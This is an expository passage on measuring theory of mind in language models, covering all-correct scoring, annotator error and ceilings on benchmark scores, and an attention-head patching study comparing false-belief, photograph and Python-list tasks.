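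If a model gets every question in a set right or every question wrong, its all-correct score equals its accuracy. At the other extreme, each mistake falls in a different set, so each one causes another set to be scored as wrong.

| Accuracy per answer | Never two mistakes in a set | Independent mistakes | Mistakes always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 97% | 82% | 83% | 97% |

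A model with 90% accuracy can have a higher all-correct score than one with 97% accuracy, by 90% to 83%, if its mistakes are clustered enough. The all-correct score reflects both accuracy and consistency, so interpreting it requires knowing the accuracy as well.

In Common-ToM, the fine-tuned Mistral's correct answers were clustered by proposition. It got 64% of the questions right overall, and for 61% of the propositions it got every question right. If all propositions had the same number of questions, it got only about 8% right on the remaining propositions, far below chance for yes/no questions. The same calculation for the untrained version gives 51%, which is about chance. Training seems to have made Mistral interpret each proposition the same way across its questions, whether or not that interpretation was correct.

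FANToM also reports how often a model answered every question about a character correctly. In June 2023, GPT-4 with chain of thought did this for 59.2% of characters, but it got only 26.6% of whole question sets right, even with the free-form questions left out. A single mistake about one character makes the whole set count as wrong, even if the model was right about everyone else.

Consistency was scored separately. A model was consistent about a character if its answerability and information access answers agreed with each other. GPT-4 was consistent for 73.4% of characters. InstructGPT with chain of thought was consistent for 58.4% and fully correct for only 35.2%. The 35.2% figure also covers the belief questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 58.4%, but InstructGPT was probably often consistent and wrong.

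*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering cope better with reworded prompts and altered tasks. It attributes their gains to finding the correct solution more reliably, rather than to a new kind of theory-of-mind reasoning. Scoring that gives credit only when every answer in a set is correct would magnify such gains. If a set has six questions and the answers are independent, raising accuracy per question from 90% to 97% raises the share of fully correct sets from 53% to 83%.

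### What if the answer key is wrong?

Suppose two annotators answer the same yes/no questions. Each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² of the questions, or 90.5%.

If a benchmark uses one annotator's answers as its gold labels, a perfect model would score 95%, because it would be marked wrong on the 5% of questions the annotator got wrong. The other annotator would score 90.5%, so a model that scores 93% may be doing better than people. But a model that scores 98% on a large test must be reproducing some of the annotator's mistakes, perhaps because its training data had the same quirks. Above 95%, scores no longer measure how well a model understands the conversation.

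All-correct scoring lowers this ceiling because one bad label can make a perfect model fail a whole set. If 3% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model gets only 83% of six-question sets right. FANToM removed the sets that crowd workers marked as wrong, but nobody knows how many bad labels remain. In DIAMONDs, people judged about 60 of 66 sampled items valid, so the ceiling there is probably between 82% and 96%. That range is too wide to compare two very good models.

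Some questions that annotators disagree on have no single right answer, as with Collin's greeting to Nina. If annotators split evenly between two good readings, even a perfect reader can expect to score only 50% on those questions. The benchmark should accept both answers or drop the question.

Agreement between annotators also depends on how it is scored. Zhu and colleagues had two people annotate gestures in the Lego puzzle. Their agreement averaged 0.495 on a scale from 0 to 1 when gestures that only one of them had noticed counted against them. Leaving those gestures out raised the average to 0.845, because most of their disagreements were about whether a gesture had occurred, not what it meant.

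Label quality may also explain part of the pattern in the Lego results. When the GPT models had to describe the finished structure from the builder's actions, they scored best on Groups 9 and 14, the two groups where the annotators agreed perfectly about the blocks' positions. The models got nothing right for Group 10, where agreement was lowest (kappa 0.587) because the annotators had given the same blocks different coordinates. But the models also got nothing right for three groups with good agreement, so unreliable labels can't be the whole explanation.

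It is a mistake to treat agreement between annotators as a human score. In the Weights Task, the annotators' F1 was 0.54 and the automatic classifier's was 0.61, but the classifier only had to sort utterances that people had already marked as relevant, most of them statements, while the annotators also had to find those utterances.

### Matching behavior or matching computation

Even with a perfect answer key, it would still be unclear what a high score means. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind largely because they define the term differently.

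When a person and a language model each infer someone's mental state from the same action, we can ask whether their inferences match, which is a question about behavior. We can also ask whether the model reaches its inference by the same computation as the person.

Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A program could store the answer to every problem it has seen and add a new entry whenever it gets one wrong. Its score would keep rising, though it would never learn to multiply. Similarly, in a false-belief story, a model might correctly say that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

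Most claims that language models have theory of mind are based on the models behaving as humans do, while most claims that they lack it are based on altered tests meant to show that their computation differs from ours. The same model can match human behavior and still compute its answers differently.

Hu and colleagues prefer to test whether a model does the same computation as people, because no benchmark can cover every behavior that theory of mind makes possible. But this is hard to check, because psychologists haven't settled what people compute. One proposal is that we have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and use it to work backwards from actions. Another is that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and a third is that we read some mental states fairly directly from what we see.

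Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, argue that a test that works for people relies on assumptions about how human minds produce the answers, and that these assumptions may not hold for a language model. They add that some of a model's errors may not show that it lacks the ability being tested, just as we often blame people's mistakes on attention or memory.

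Even someone who only wants software to take meeting minutes would benefit from knowing how it gets its answers, as well as how it behaves. No one can test the software on every meeting in advance, and knowing how it works would help predict where it will fail.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) traces how models' responses to false-belief tasks develop alongside abilities that are likely preconditions for them. Another approach is to examine a model's internal workings.

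### A food truck, a photograph and a Python list

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, you might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond hasn't understood it. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the model's answer changes.

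*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studies two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In another version, Alice sees the move before she leaves. The model has to say where she would go to find the truck.

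The researchers tested each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two versions of a story, copied the heads' outputs from the first run into the second one at a time, and measured how far each copy pushed the model towards a different answer.

The attention heads that mattered fell into two largely separate groups. Heads in the middle-to-late layers signalled whether Alice's belief had diverged from the current state of the world. Heads in later layers retrieved the answer, and the divergence signal influenced whether they attended to the old location or the new one.

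Sahin and colleagues then wrote variants of the problem that don't involve Alice's beliefs. In one, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. In another, a Python program defines `b` from a list `a` and then changes `a`. If the program used `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps the old values, but if it used `b = a`, `b` changes too.

Mostly the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks, and correlations between their effects in different tasks ranged from 0.76 to 0.87. The researchers also added the divergence signal from one task to the model while it worked on another. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. On the belief stories, the signal from the photograph task shifted the answer by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the 20.9 from the belief stories' own signal. The signal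 from the Python task shifted it by 15.6.

Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph questions and 36% of the code signal's effect on code questions. This suggests that the tasks share at least part of a mechanism.

These results count against the idea that the models had just memorized false-belief stories, since a Python list doesn't resemble one. They also suggest that the models reach the same answers as people in a partly different way, if people have machinery dedicated to beliefs. Brain imaging has found that one region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though not all studies agree on how specialized it is. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the models also have belief-specific machinery that their method missed.

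### Can a general mechanism track beliefs?

A mechanism can track beliefs even if it also has other uses. PDDL-Mind, for example, uses planning software that wasn't built to represent minds. Similarly, if Ben writes down what Chloe has been told in the notebook he uses for shopping lists, he is still tracking what she believes, because the entry is about her, he updates it when she learns something, and he consults it before answering.

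The experiments partly meet this standard. The divergence signal depended on whether Alice had seen the truck move, and changing the signal changed the answer. But Sahin and colleagues think belief tracking may use a general mechanism for looking up stored values.

But they haven't shown that the signal is tied to a particular person. Each story has one question about one person's belief, with only two possible answers, so a model can answer correctly by tracking only whether that belief is out of date. That may not be enough in a group conversation. Suppose a meeting moves from two to three while Chloe is out, and then from three to four while both Chloe and Ben are out. Ana now believes the meeting is at four, Ben believes it's at three, and Chloe believes it's at two. Ben's and Chloe's beliefs are both out of date, so a signal that marks only that can't determine which of the two earlier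 times is the right answer for each of them.

Researchers could run this test by asking about Ben and then Chloe, using the same transcript, and copying head outputs between the two runs. If some heads carry each person's own belief, copying their outputs from the question about Ben into the question about Chloe should change the model's answer for Chloe from two to three. Sahin and colleagues call comparing two people's stored values an important next step.

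Nested beliefs are even harder. After the corridor conversation in the original office case, everyone correctly believes that the meeting is at three, so a mechanism that compares each person's belief about the time with the actual time would detect no error. But Ana still thinks that Chloe expects to meet at two. To detect this error, the model has to compare what Ana thinks Chloe believes with what Chloe actually believes.
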